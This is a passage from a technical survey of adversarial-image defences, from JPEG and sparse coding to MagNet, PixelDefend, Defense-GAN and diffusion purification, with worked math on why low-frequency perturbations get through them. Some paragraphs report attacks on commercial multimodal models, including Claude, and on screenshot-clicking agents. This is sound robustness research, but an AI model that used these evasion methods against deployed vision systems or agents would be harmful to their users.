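A more serious objection is that many of these defences also fail against attacks with no restriction on frequency. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the winning denoiser with ordinary PGD. The denoiser is a neural network with no randomness, so they could compute the gradient through the whole pipeline. With perturbations limited to 4/255, they reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded every time.

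The other preprocessors do no better. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the second-placed defence, random resizing and padding, to 0% with perturbations of l-infinity size 0.031. They did the same to a defence that used a set of input transformations. The earlier BPDA results showed that sparse coding has the same problem.

An attacker with full access therefore doesn't need smooth perturbations. The denoiser fails against them, but it has weak points at other frequencies too. Athalye and Carlini go further and argue that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful", where an oblivious attacker doesn't know that a defence is present. In their experience, defences that fail in white-box tests also tend to fail in black-box ones.

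However, a defence can still hinder attackers who have no gradient through it, and the perturbation's frequency matters in these cases. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, note that the denoiser and random resizing had both failed in white-box tests but withstood the transfer attacks in the 2017 competition. Their entry, which blurred the gradient at each step of the attack, won the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses. The low-frequency boundary attack on JPEG also lacked a gradient through the defence, since it used only the classifier's labels.

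Even an attacker who could imitate the defence may prefer low-frequency perturbations. Zhang, Yi and colleagues point out that an attack built for one JPEG setting can fail at another, giving the example of a perturbation made for quality 50 that fails at quality 75. A low-frequency perturbation doesn't depend on the exact setting in this way, which is useful when a website may compress a picture differently than the attacker expected.

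Several papers from 2026 suggest that the gap still exists. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that find the right place to click on a screenshot. JPEG compression at quality 75 and a mild blur both substantially reduced the success of its attacks, which weren't designed to survive either step. The paper warns that this doesn't establish robustness against attacks that are designed to survive them. JPEG also lowered one model's accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.2% to 79.3%.

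*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) introduces FRA-Attack, which shifts towards lower frequencies by weakening the high frequencies in the gradient. It outperformed an earlier attack, M-Attack-V2, on three closed commercial models that accept images and text, whether the images were JPEG-compressed, blurred or cropped. On Claude, its success rate was 9.3 points higher under JPEG and 16.0 points higher under cropping. The larger gain under cropping fits the point about alignment, since cropping and enlarging a picture disrupts low frequencies less. But the test compared two complete attacks rather than two masks of equal size, so other differences between the attacks may have contributed. It also left out learned defences.

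Preprocessing doesn't always stop noisy attacks either. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026), six preprocessing defences failed against plain FGSM on MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two compact networks for small devices. They partly worked on ResNet-50 when the perturbation was small. The EfficientNetB0 figures need some caution because the attack succeeded on every image at the smallest perturbation size tested, and the measured image quality didn't change with perturbation size, which the paper attributes to scaling inside the network.

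*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two standard diffusion purifiers under an adaptive low-frequency attack, even though such purifiers are much more powerful than the preprocessors of 2017.

### Sparse coding remains untested

No published experiment appears to have attacked a sparse-coding defence with perturbations restricted to low frequencies. The closest of the designs described earlier is the attack that Sun and colleagues built from their own dictionary.

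Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021), in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*, rebuild a picture from a small number of cosine coefficients. They criticise earlier defences of this type for assuming that perturbations are high-frequency, and they cite evidence that low-frequency ones are more effective. They say that their own method can counter both, but they do not test it against low-frequency attacks, arguing that MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures are too small to have a varied range of frequencies.

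Smooth attacks should therefore have little advantage on such pictures, but this doesn't show that the defence removes them. Sharma and colleagues ran low-frequency attacks on CIFAR-10 without difficulty.

The mathematics of the method suggests that it would let many of them through. It has several ways of recovering the coefficients and chooses between them according to what the reconstruction leaves over. The default, an algorithm called CoSaMP, looks for the $k$ coefficients that best explain the picture. Since cosine waves are perpendicular to each other, these are simply the $k$ largest, with $k=80$ of 784 on MNIST and $k=300$ of 1,024 per colour channel on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of a coefficient that stays among the $k$ largest passes through unchanged. The alternatives solve

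$$\min_z \|z\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|Az-y\|_2\le\eta ,$$

where $y$ is the attacked picture, $A$ turns coefficients into pixels, and $\eta$ is the assumed size of the perturbation. With perpendicular waves, this amounts to soft thresholding, which also preserves changes to large coefficients.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered coefficients is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sigma_k+D\,\eta ,$$

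where $C$ and $D$ are constants and $\sigma_k$ is the total size of the clean picture's coefficients outside its $k$ largest. Even if the clean picture has only $k$ nonzero coefficients, so that the first term is zero, the bound still allows an error proportional to the perturbation. It therefore guarantees that the reconstruction won't make things much worse, but not that it will remove the attack.

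The experiments give little reason for confidence on this point. On MNIST images attacked with BIM, an iterative method, the defence raised accuracy from 0% to 99.7%, higher than the 98.45% it scored on clean images. The attacks appear to have targeted the classifier without the reconstruction, which would make this a grey-box test.

The argument that low-frequency perturbations get through sparse coding therefore depends on the theory and on results for other preprocessors. The learned denoiser is the most relevant, because it also rebuilds the image from what it has learned about clean pictures. JPEG is also a fair comparison, since it rewrites small blocks as cosine coefficients and rounds most of the small coefficients to zero. The sign-based defence by Bakiskan and colleagues least resembles these two, and neither the theory nor these experiments give a clear prediction for it.

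## Autoencoders and early generative models as complements

A sparse coder that works on small patches can't detect whether a gentle change in brightness fits the rest of the picture. Autoencoders and generative models learn from whole images, so in principle they could. Four defences of this kind from 2017 and 2018 each add something that a dictionary or a frequency filter lacks. MagNet can refuse to classify an image. The representation-guided denoiser learns from the classifier's outputs instead of from pixels. PixelDefend estimates how likely an image is, and Defense-GAN gives the classifier only images that its generator can produce. Their designers tested them on standard attacks that didn't restrict the perturbation's frequencies. Sharma and colleagues later ran low-frequency attacks on the guided denoiser, but for the other three, we have to infer the effect of a smooth perturbation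 from their designs.

### What a denoising autoencoder learns to remove

To train a denoising autoencoder, researchers add random noise $n$ to clean images and adjust the encoder and decoder to minimise the average of

$$\|D(E(x+n))-x\|_2^2 .$$

An autoencoder outputs an image of the same size as its input, and a defence passes this image to the classifier. According to Liao and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio were the first to propose this defence, in 2014, and tested it on MNIST digits.

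The loss measures only how well the network removes the kind of noise used in training. With Gaussian noise, the easiest way to reduce the error is to suppress fine detail, where photographs have little power, and leave broad patterns alone. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise of size 0.025, or about six brightness levels. By the gain formula for a linear denoiser, half of a perturbation survives in waves whose coefficients are typically as large as the noise, and 99% survives where the coefficients are typically 0.25. In a picture 32 pixels wide, a coefficient of 0.25 changes no pixel by more than four brightness levels. Low-frequency waves in photographs are usually much stronger than that, so nearly all of a smooth perturbation should get through.

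Training on smooth noise instead wouldn't help a linear denoiser much. Suppose the strength of a slow wave typically varies by 80 brightness levels between photographs, a coefficient of 5, and the training noise adds the same wave at 8 levels, a coefficient of 0.5. The gain is $25/(25+0.25)$, or 0.99. The perturbation is so small compared with ordinary differences in lighting that filtering it out would remove more image content than perturbation.

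A non-linear network could do better by using context, such as the direction of the light elsewhere in the scene, but the CIFAR-10 autoencoder in MagNet has very little context to use. It has three layers of 3-by-3 filters and never shrinks the image, so each output pixel depends on an area only 7 pixels wide. Across that area, a low-frequency perturbation is little more than a shift in brightness.

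### MagNet's detector and reformer

MagNet uses its autoencoders for two jobs. A detector measures the reconstruction error,

$$\|x-\mathrm{ae}(x)\|_p ,$$

where $\mathrm{ae}(x)$ is the autoencoder's output and $p$ is 1 or 2, and rejects the image if the error is above a threshold. Meng and Chen set the thresholds using clean images only. On CIFAR-10, they let the detector wrongly reject at most 0.5% of clean validation pictures. If an image passes, the reformer replaces it with $\mathrm{ae}(x)$ and sends that to an unmodified classifier. The idea is that the detector catches images far from anything in the training data, while the reformer repairs those that are only slightly off.

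The two jobs depend on the same gain. If the autoencoder keeps a fraction $g$ of a perturbation, then approximately

$$\mathrm{ae}(x+\delta)\approx \mathrm{ae}(x)+g\,\delta ,\qquad (x+\delta)-\mathrm{ae}(x+\delta)\approx \big[x-\mathrm{ae}(x)\big]+(1-g)\,\delta .$$

The classifier receives $g\delta$, and only the remaining $(1-g)\delta$ adds to the reconstruction error, so the detector is least sensitive to the perturbations that the reformer fails to remove.

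Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by eight brightness levels produces a perturbation with an l2 norm of 1.74. If the perturbation is fine noise and the autoencoder passes it with a gain of 0.1, 0.17 reaches the classifier and 1.57 appears in the reconstruction error. With a smooth perturbation and a gain of 0.99, those figures are 1.72 and 0.017. The smooth perturbation would have to be 90 times larger than the noise to add as much to the error.

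Meng and Chen acknowledge that their detector works less well when the reconstruction error is small. For CIFAR-10 they added another check, which runs the classifier on the image before and after the autoencoder and compares the two sets of class probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. The check works when the autoencoder removes enough of the attack to change the classifier's answer. A smooth perturbation passes through almost unaltered, so the classifier should give the same wrong answer both times. The check might still catch a perturbation that is barely large enough to change the answer, since losing 1% of it could restore the correct one, but an attacker can avoid this by making the perturbation slightly larger.

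In published tests, MagNet performed well against attackers who know the classifier but not the defence, which Meng and Chen call a black-box setting. They count an attacked image as handled if MagNet either rejects it or labels it correctly. On MNIST, MagNet handled more than 99% of the images for nine of ten attacks and 92% for the tenth. On CIFAR-10, it handled between 76.3% and 100%, depending on the attack, but reduced accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

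The detector and reformer also compensated for each other. The Carlini-Wagner attack lets the attacker set how confidently the classifier should be wrong, and higher confidence needs a larger perturbation. As Meng and Chen raised the confidence, the reformer became less effective and the detector more so. The combined figure dipped in between but stayed above 80%. With smooth perturbations this dip would probably be much wider, because the reformer would fail early while the reconstruction error grew very slowly.

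Accuracy was zero against an attacker who knew the reformer's weights. To counter this, Meng and Chen trained eight different autoencoders and picked one at random for each test. When an attack was computed for one autoencoder, accuracy stayed above 90% if MagNet used another, and averaged about 81% over the random choice. This protects against perturbations fitted to one network's weights, but a smooth perturbation doesn't need such fitting. All eight autoencoders learned from the same photographs, so they should all preserve low-frequency patterns.

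Later attacks further weakened the case for MagNet. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated it with perturbations only slightly larger than an undefended classifier requires. They also used an existing attack to defeat APE-GAN, which repairs images with a generative network, on every image. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) describes an attack called EAD, which weakened MagNet on both datasets simply by using a different type of perturbation, one limited in l1 size, even though the attacker didn't know the defence was there. Sun and colleagues list MagNet's accuracy under BPDA on CIFAR-10 as 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

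### A denoiser guided by the classifier

Liao and colleagues began with denoisers that minimise the difference in pixels, $\|\hat{x}-x\|_1$, between the denoised image and the clean one. They trained on attacked images instead of random noise. Their best network reduced the average pixel error of large perturbations from 0.044 to 0.016, yet accuracy was no higher than with no defence. The small remainder grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until its effect was close to that of the original attack. They therefore replaced the loss with

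$$L=\|f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $f_l$ is the output of a late layer of the classifier. One version uses the last convolutional layer and another uses the logits, the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet pictures. The autoencoder squeezes the picture through a bottleneck. The U-net has extra connections that carry fine detail past the bottleneck. It predicts the perturbation and subtracts it from the input.

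| Denoiser | No attack | Grey-box, 4/255 | Grey-box, 16/255 | Transfer, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
| U-net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| U-net, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

The paper calls the grey-box attacks "white-box", but acknowledges in a footnote that they don't take the denoiser into account. With the logit loss, the denoised images had more pixel error than the attacked ones. The denoiser was removing some of the perturbation, but also adding a change that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer.

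This loss could in principle train the network to remove low-frequency perturbations, because it penalises a smooth perturbation as much as a noisy one that changes the logits equally, however small either is in pixels. But the network can only learn to counter the perturbations it is trained on. Liao and colleagues trained it on 210,000 attacked versions of 30,000 pictures, made with FGSM and its iterative form at sizes from 1 to 16 brightness levels. If the energy of those perturbations was spread as evenly as Zhang and colleagues measured for PGD, only about 1/64 of it was in the 28-by-28 block of lowest frequencies.

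Subtracting a predicted perturbation fails when the U-net doesn't recognise the perturbation, because the prediction is then near zero and the perturbation stays in the image almost unchanged. A bottleneck, by default, removes whatever the latent representation can't hold. That may be why the plain autoencoder did better than the U-net under the grey-box attacks with the same pixel loss, although it lost 18 points on clean images.

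The competition version gave no protection against the low-frequency attacks of Sharma and colleagues, even though it had been trained on 14 kinds of attack. Liao and colleagues suggest that future work could choose better training attacks, including ones generated by another neural network, but they don't mention low-frequency attacks.

One of their results gives some reason to think such training could work. With a denoiser trained on 750 ImageNet classes, the classifier scored 65.7% on attacked pictures from the other 250, compared with 15.3% without it. The denoiser had evidently learned something about the perturbations that didn't depend on the objects, and it might do the same with smooth perturbations. However, it would have to distinguish them from real shading, which is harder than recognising noise.

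### PixelDefend's search for a likelier image

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, start from the hypothesis that adversarial images are improbable ones. They estimate probability with PixelCNN, a generative model that works through a picture row by row and gives a probability for each possible value of a pixel, given all the pixels before it:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

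On CIFAR-10, adversarial perturbations of eight brightness levels made images systematically less probable. Random noise of the same size did too, although it barely affected the classifier.

To purify an image $x$, PixelDefend looks for a more probable one close to it:

$$\max_{x^*}\;p(x^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{defend}} .$$

An exact solution is infeasible to compute, so the algorithm goes through the pixels in order and sets each colour value to the most probable one within $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ of the original. Song and colleagues set this limit to 16 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. A limit that is too small leaves the attack in place, while one that is too large would make every output look much the same.

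The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under whichever of their attacks was strongest. The attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier.

| | No attack | 2 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 92% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet with PixelDefend | 85–88% | 71% | 46% | 24% |
| ResNet, adversarial training (BIM) | 87% | 74% | 32% | 6% |
| ResNet, adversarial training (FGSM), with PixelDefend | 86–88% | 81% | 69% | 56% |

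To follow a smooth perturbation through the algorithm, consider how PixelCNN arrives at its probabilities. Nearby pixels are usually the best guide to a pixel's value, so a perturbation makes a picture improbable mainly by disturbing the differences between neighbours. A wave of amplitude $A$ and period $T$ changes those differences by at most $2A\sin(\pi/T)$ along its direction. For an amplitude of eight brightness levels:

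| Period (pixels) | Largest change between neighbours (levels) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 |
| 16 | 3.1 |
| 32 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 0.8 |

The last row is the slowest wave in a CIFAR-10 picture, which makes half a cycle from edge to edge. It changes most neighbouring pixels by the same whole number of levels, so the probabilities hardly change. PixelDefend's limit of 16 levels would allow it to undo this wave, but the local probabilities would barely favour doing so. The model also uses more distant pixels, so a perturbation that made the lighting implausible could still lower the probability. No experiment in the paper shows by how much.

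Some smooth perturbations may even make a picture more probable, for instance by evening out existing shading. Song and colleagues found that changes that lower a picture's probability under PixelCNN are much easier to detect than changes that raise it. Their detector flags a picture if its probability ranks unusually low compared with those of the training images, and their adaptive version of PixelDefend leaves a picture alone if its probability is above a threshold. Both would miss a perturbation that keeps the probability high.

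Song and colleagues also tried to attack the complete pipeline, spending about ten hours per 100 images, but failed because the gradients vanished on the way through the purifier. They took the failure as evidence that such attacks are hard to find. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to get around the vanishing gradients and reduced accuracy to 9%, the figure that Sun and colleagues list. They also found that putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust than the classifier alone. The gain in the last row of the accuracy table therefore holds only against attacks that ignore the purifier.

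For such attackers, Sun and colleagues compared three ways of rebuilding CIFAR-10 images, without retraining the classifier on the rebuilt images. Under the iterative attack BIM, accuracy was 18.0% with no defence, 43.1% with MagNet, 77.3% with PixelDefend and 75.3% with their grouped sparse coding. In their example pictures, MagNet left some of the perturbation visible, while PixelDefend smoothed too much and sometimes added coloured blotches. One would expect oversmoothing from a method that always chooses the most probable value. It suggests that PixelDefend acts mainly on fine detail, much like the filters and dictionaries it might complement.

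### Defense-GAN's search for a latent vector

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns a short random vector $z$ into an image, and a second network that tries to tell these images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated images realistic. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, keep only the generator $G$. For an input $x$, they look for the latent vector whose image matches it best,

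$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 ,$$

and classify $G(z^*)$. The defence has no encoder. It takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points and uses the best match.

The effect on a small perturbation follows from the same algebra as in sparse coding. If the clean image is one that the generator can produce exactly, and the search succeeds, the output moves by approximately

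$$J(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}\delta ,$$

where the columns of $J$ show how the generated image changes when each entry of $z$ changes slightly. These columns play the part of the chosen atoms. Whatever the generator can imitate by adjusting $z$ survives, and whatever it can't imitate disappears.

Defense-GAN can therefore remove a smooth perturbation, but only if no generated image matches it. On MNIST, it should often be able to do so. The digits have black backgrounds, so a generator trained on them can't produce a faint grey glow in one corner, and the search would remove it. A slightly thicker stroke is also fairly smooth, but it would survive because it resembles normal handwriting. A generator for photographs has to reproduce scenes in many kinds of lighting, so it could imitate many more smooth perturbations. Samangouei and colleagues show that an ideal generator would reproduce every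 clean image almost exactly. That generator would give the best accuracy on clean images, but it would also let through the largest number of smooth perturbations.

The search can keep fine perturbations too. Samangouei and colleagues found that more search steps always improved accuracy on clean images, but that under an FGSM attack accuracy started to fall after a certain number of steps, because the search began to fit some of the perturbation. The deep image prior has the same problem. Samangouei and colleagues didn't examine which frequencies the search reproduced first.

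Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracies between 91.6% and 98.9% under white-box attacks on MNIST. They computed gradients through every step of the search, which Athalye and colleagues suspect broke the gradients. One sign of this was that the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the most vulnerable model on at most 30% of images, even though its perturbations had no size limit. The reported results were weaker on Fashion-MNIST, whose pictures of clothes vary more. In a transfer attack with an l-infinity perturbation size of 0.3, accuracy was 93.1% on the digits and 51.3% on the clothes, though perturbations of that size also make the clothes hard for people to recognise.

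Athalye and colleagues then tested the principle behind the defence. They searched for adversarial images among the generator's own outputs by minimising

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong and $c$ sets the balance. They found one for every test image, with perturbations only 1.46 times as large as those needed without a defence. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so even an ideal Defense-GAN would have 0% accuracy against them. The real search is imperfect and moved the images enough to spoil the attack. A separate BPDA attack reduced accuracy to 55%. Part of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness thus came from a poor match between input and output, which is hard to preserve while improving the generator. Athalye and colleagues didn't measure the frequencies of these perturbations, but the experiment shows that staying within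 the range of realistic images doesn't make a perturbation harmless.

Samangouei and colleagues also use the final matching error $\|G(z^*)-x\|_2^2$ to detect attacks. This method has the same weakness as MagNet's detector, because a perturbation the generator can imitate adds almost nothing to the error. Even FGSM attacks were difficult to detect at low false-alarm rates when the perturbation was very small.

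### Combining reconstructions

If a sparse coder feeds its output to an autoencoder, or the reverse, their gains multiply, at least approximately. Two stages that each keep 10% of fine noise leave 1% of it, but two stages that keep 99% and 95% of a slow wave leave 94%. Chaining the two models therefore removes more fine noise, but it would help against smooth perturbations only if one stage had a low gain for them, as Defense-GAN may have on digits.

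Sun and colleagues use their autoencoder only to choose the dictionary. They decided against reconstructing the image with a generative network because the network could itself be attacked, and because the generative models of the time worked only on small images. Generative models have since improved, so the second reason no longer applies, but the first still does.

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, measured how much of a perturbation a defence would have to remove. Unlike any real defender, they knew the exact perturbation and could delete chosen parts of it without changing the underlying image. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet pictures on a ResNet-152 and used a wavelet transform to split each perturbation into one low-frequency band and three bands of finer detail. Deleting only the low band or only the fine detail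 restored little accuracy. Deleting parts of both raised accuracy under PGD to between 70% and 72%, compared with 79% on clean pictures.

So even an ordinary attack leaves enough low-frequency perturbation to fool the classifier after a perfect filter removes the high frequencies. The low band here is broad, with periods down to about four pixels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the lowest frequencies. Niu and colleagues also deleted parts of the perturbation from an autoencoder's latent representation. Removing three quarters of the perturbation there brought accuracy under PGD to only about 48%.

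They conclude that a defence should treat low and high frequencies separately, and they built an autoencoder that compresses the two kinds of features differently. With PGD perturbations of 8/255, it kept 53.7% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for JPEG compression and 44.8% for adversarial training, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 78.9% to 70%. Single-step FGSM reduced accuracy more than PGD, to 37.3%. Since PGD is normally the stronger attack, this suggests that the perturbations weren't fitted to the complete defence. None of the three attacks in the comparison restricted the perturbation to low frequencies.

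*Trans-defense*, by Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), is a more recent hybrid. Its denoiser is a transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of its input. The denoiser receives the image together with its wavelet details at three scales, and a retrained classifier labels the result. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 13 brightness levels, accuracy under four standard attacks was between 83% and 84%, compared with 69% to 75% without retraining the classifier.

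Pramanick and colleagues chose this design because they observed that attacks damage the fine-detail bands most. Three of the four bands in a wavelet transform contain fine detail, so a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies would have 75% of its energy there. Photographs have little energy in those bands, so the damage there looks even worse. The observation describes standard attacks and gives no protection against an attacker who targets the remaining, low-frequency band.

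The three scales give the network some information about slow waves. With the simplest wavelet, which takes averages and differences of neighbouring pixels, a wave with a period of 16 pixels has only 4% of its energy in the finest details but about 41% in the third scale. For a period of 32 pixels, the third scale contains about 14%. The transformer could also compare shading across the whole picture, which MagNet's small filters can't. But Pramanick and colleagues trained and tested the network on standard attacks. They ran neither a low-frequency attack nor one that includes the denoiser, so it is unknown whether the network would use this information to remove a smooth perturbation.

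## What diffusion purification does to each frequency band

Diffusion models have largely replaced the autoencoders and GANs of 2017 and 2018 as purifiers. They produce realistic full-sized photographs, so in principle they could remove a smooth patch of brightness that doesn't fit the scene. But they work by removing random noise, and a denoiser has a high gain in frequency bands where the image is much stronger than the noise. The defender chooses the noise level when using the model, and that choice strongly affects which bands have a high gain.

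### Adding noise and removing it again

Most later purifiers build on DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced. Its first stage mixes the attacked image $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ with Gaussian noise $n$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a}\;x_{\mathrm{adv}}+\sqrt{1-a}\;n .$$

The remaining signal fraction, $a$, falls from 1 at time $t=0$, when the image has no added noise, to almost 0 at $t=1$, when it is almost entirely noise. The defender stops adding noise at a chosen time $t^*$, which was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet in the main l-infinity tests.

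In the second stage, a diffusion model trained on clean images runs backwards from $t^*$ to 0. Each step moves the image towards more probable ones and adds a little fresh noise. An ImageNet image needs about 150 steps of size 0.001. An unmodified classifier then labels the result.

Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart as the noise increases. This holds for any kind of perturbation, so it says nothing specific about smooth ones. They also prove that, with high probability, the purified image $\hat{x}$ satisfies

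$$\|\hat{x}-x\|_2\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2+C\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a}}+\frac{C_s}{2}\ln\frac1a ,$$

where $x$ is the clean image and $C$ and $C_s$ are constants. The first term is the full length of the perturbation, and the other two grow with the noise. The bound is therefore smallest with no noise at all. It limits the damage to the image but doesn't show that any of the perturbation disappears.

In the original tests, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained model that used the same network and no extra data. These tests computed gradients by solving a second equation backwards, which saves memory, but Lee and Kim found in 2023 that this method overestimates robustness. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) report 56.8% accuracy for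 DiffPure under PGD with a better approximation of the gradient.

### Equal noise, unequal image content

The noise is equally strong in every DCT coefficient because the transform preserves length, as a rotation does. *DCTdiff* (2024), a diffusion model that generates DCT coefficients instead of pixels, also adds equally strong noise to every coefficient.

Image content is far from equal. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, describe the effect with a signal-to-noise ratio for each frequency,

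$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{a\,S}{1-a},$$

where $S$ is the variance of the image content at that frequency. At any given time, the ratio is highest where $S$ is largest. The noise therefore covers fine detail first and broad shapes last, and the model restores them in the opposite order. *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022) had already explained the coarse-to-fine order in this way. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) found similar trends in the compressed latent representations with which many current image and video models work.

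A rough calculation gives the time at which the noise becomes as strong as each wave. Take a 224-pixel picture whose pixel values typically differ from their average by 0.25, and assume that power is exactly inversely proportional to the square of frequency. The $j$-th wave along a row then has $S\approx286/j^2$. With the common linear noise schedule, and allowing for the −1 to 1 pixel scale that diffusion models usually use, the noise becomes as strong as the hundredth wave at about $t=0.10$, the 27th at 0.30, the tenth at 0.50 and the first at 0.84. The 27th is the highest-frequency wave along a row in the 28-by-28 low-frequency block.

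### How much noise hides a perturbation

A perturbation with an l2 size of 1 adds 0.0026 to each coefficient if it is spread evenly over all 150,528 coefficients of a 224-pixel colour image. If it is confined to the 2,352 coefficients of the low-frequency block, it adds 0.021 to each, which is eight times as much. The defender would need noise eight times as strong to hide the low-frequency perturbation equally well in each coefficient.

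Noise is less selective than this comparison suggests. Someone who knew the perturbation's pattern could combine the evidence from all the coefficients, and the total would depend only on the perturbation's l2 size divided by the noise level. At $t^*=0.15$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.26 in each coefficient relative to the image, so the combined signal is 3.8 standard deviations for both perturbations, and the noise hides them equally well.

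The difference comes from the second stage. The diffusion model has no information about the attack and can only judge which pictures are probable. Dividing the noisy image by $\sqrt a$ gives the attacked image plus noise with variance $(1-a)/a$, and putting this into the earlier formula for a denoiser's gain gives

$$g=\frac{S}{S+(1-a)/a}=\frac{aS}{aS+1-a},$$

with $S$ measured on the model's own pixel scale. An appendix by Nie and colleagues contains the same result in a different form. To check their gradients, they solved the purifier exactly for Gaussian data, and multiplying their derivative by the factor $\sqrt a$ from the first stage gives $g$.

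For the 224-pixel example at $t^*=0.15$, purification keeps about 90% of the length of a perturbation spread over the low-frequency block and 25% of one spread over all coefficients. These figures come from a Gaussian model of photographs, and a real diffusion model may do better by using context.

The DiffPure paper reports a related limitation, that the method cannot defend against colour-related corruptions because diffusion models are sensitive to image colours. A uniform colour cast has the lowest possible spatial frequency, so its gain should be close to 1.

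### Random changes in the low frequencies

Some measurements seem to contradict this account. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) compared images before and after purification. Resizing mainly changed the higher frequencies, but GridPure, which repeatedly applies weak diffusion purification, greatly changed the low ones.

The Gaussian model predicts this. The output is a random draw from the images that could have produced the noisy input, and its mean squared difference from the clean image is $2g\sigma^2$ for each coefficient, where $\sigma^2=(1-a)/a$. Half of this comes from uncertainty about the clean image and half from the random draw. Purification therefore changes a coefficient most where the gain is highest. At $t^*=0.15$, the typical change is 0.37 for the slowest waves and 0.10 for the fastest waves along a row. The fastest waves are weak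 in the clean image, so even replacing them completely is a small change.

A random change doesn't cancel a perturbation. A smooth wave with an amplitude of 4/255 across a whole colour image has an l2 norm of about 4.3. If most of the wave survives purification, it moves the output about eleven times as far in the wave's direction as the random changes typically do.

Purification also has a weakness at high frequencies, but of a different kind. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) tries to protect personal photographs from people who purify them before training an image generator on them. It targets high frequencies because purification has less control over them than over coarse structure. The perturbation acts on the purification model, so that the fine detail the model fills in takes on a grid pattern.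 The Gaussian gain can't describe this effect, because the perturbation doesn't simply pass through the model. An attacker with access to the purifier therefore has more options than smooth perturbations.

### Why more noise erases the object

A defender can lower the gain at low frequencies by adding more noise, but this weakens the image's low frequencies as well as the attack's. The table shows the gains calculated for the 224-pixel example alongside the ImageNet accuracies that Pei and colleagues list for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, under PGD at 4/255.

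| $t^*$ | Signal left, $a$ | Gain, wave 1 | Gain, wave 10 | Gain, wave 27 | Gain, wave 100 | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

Moving from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers accuracy on clean images by one point and raises it under attack by nearly eight. At 0.4, accuracy falls both with and without an attack. At this setting, only 28% of the 27th wave comes from the input, and the model fills in the rest from what is common in photographs. The picture looks plausible, but the fur or feathers may belong to another species. The slowest wave still has a gain of almost 1.

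Removing half of the tenth wave would require $t^*$ of about 0.5, well past the point at which DiffPure's accuracy begins to fall. Fine perturbations take much less noise to remove. The gain for the hundredth wave is already down to 0.18 at $t^*=0.2$.

The order in which frequencies disappear depends on how the noise is spread across them. Falck and colleagues built EqualSNR, a diffusion model whose noise is stronger at low frequencies, so that the signal-to-noise ratio is the same at every frequency. It generated standard test images about as well as an ordinary diffusion model and produced better fine detail. In a purifier, it would give every frequency the same gain in the Gaussian model, so smooth and fine perturbations would shrink equally. But if it halved a smooth perturbation, the diffusion model would also have to fill in half of the picture's broad layout. Falck and colleagues designed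 EqualSNR for image generation and did not test it as a defence.

### FreqPure and the damage done by ordinary attacks

In their conference slides, Pei and colleagues say that strong noise in purification destroys information about the object, but that using the input image to guide the denoising brings the perturbation back. They designed their method, FreqPure, to avoid both problems by taking guidance only from the parts of the input that attacks barely damage.

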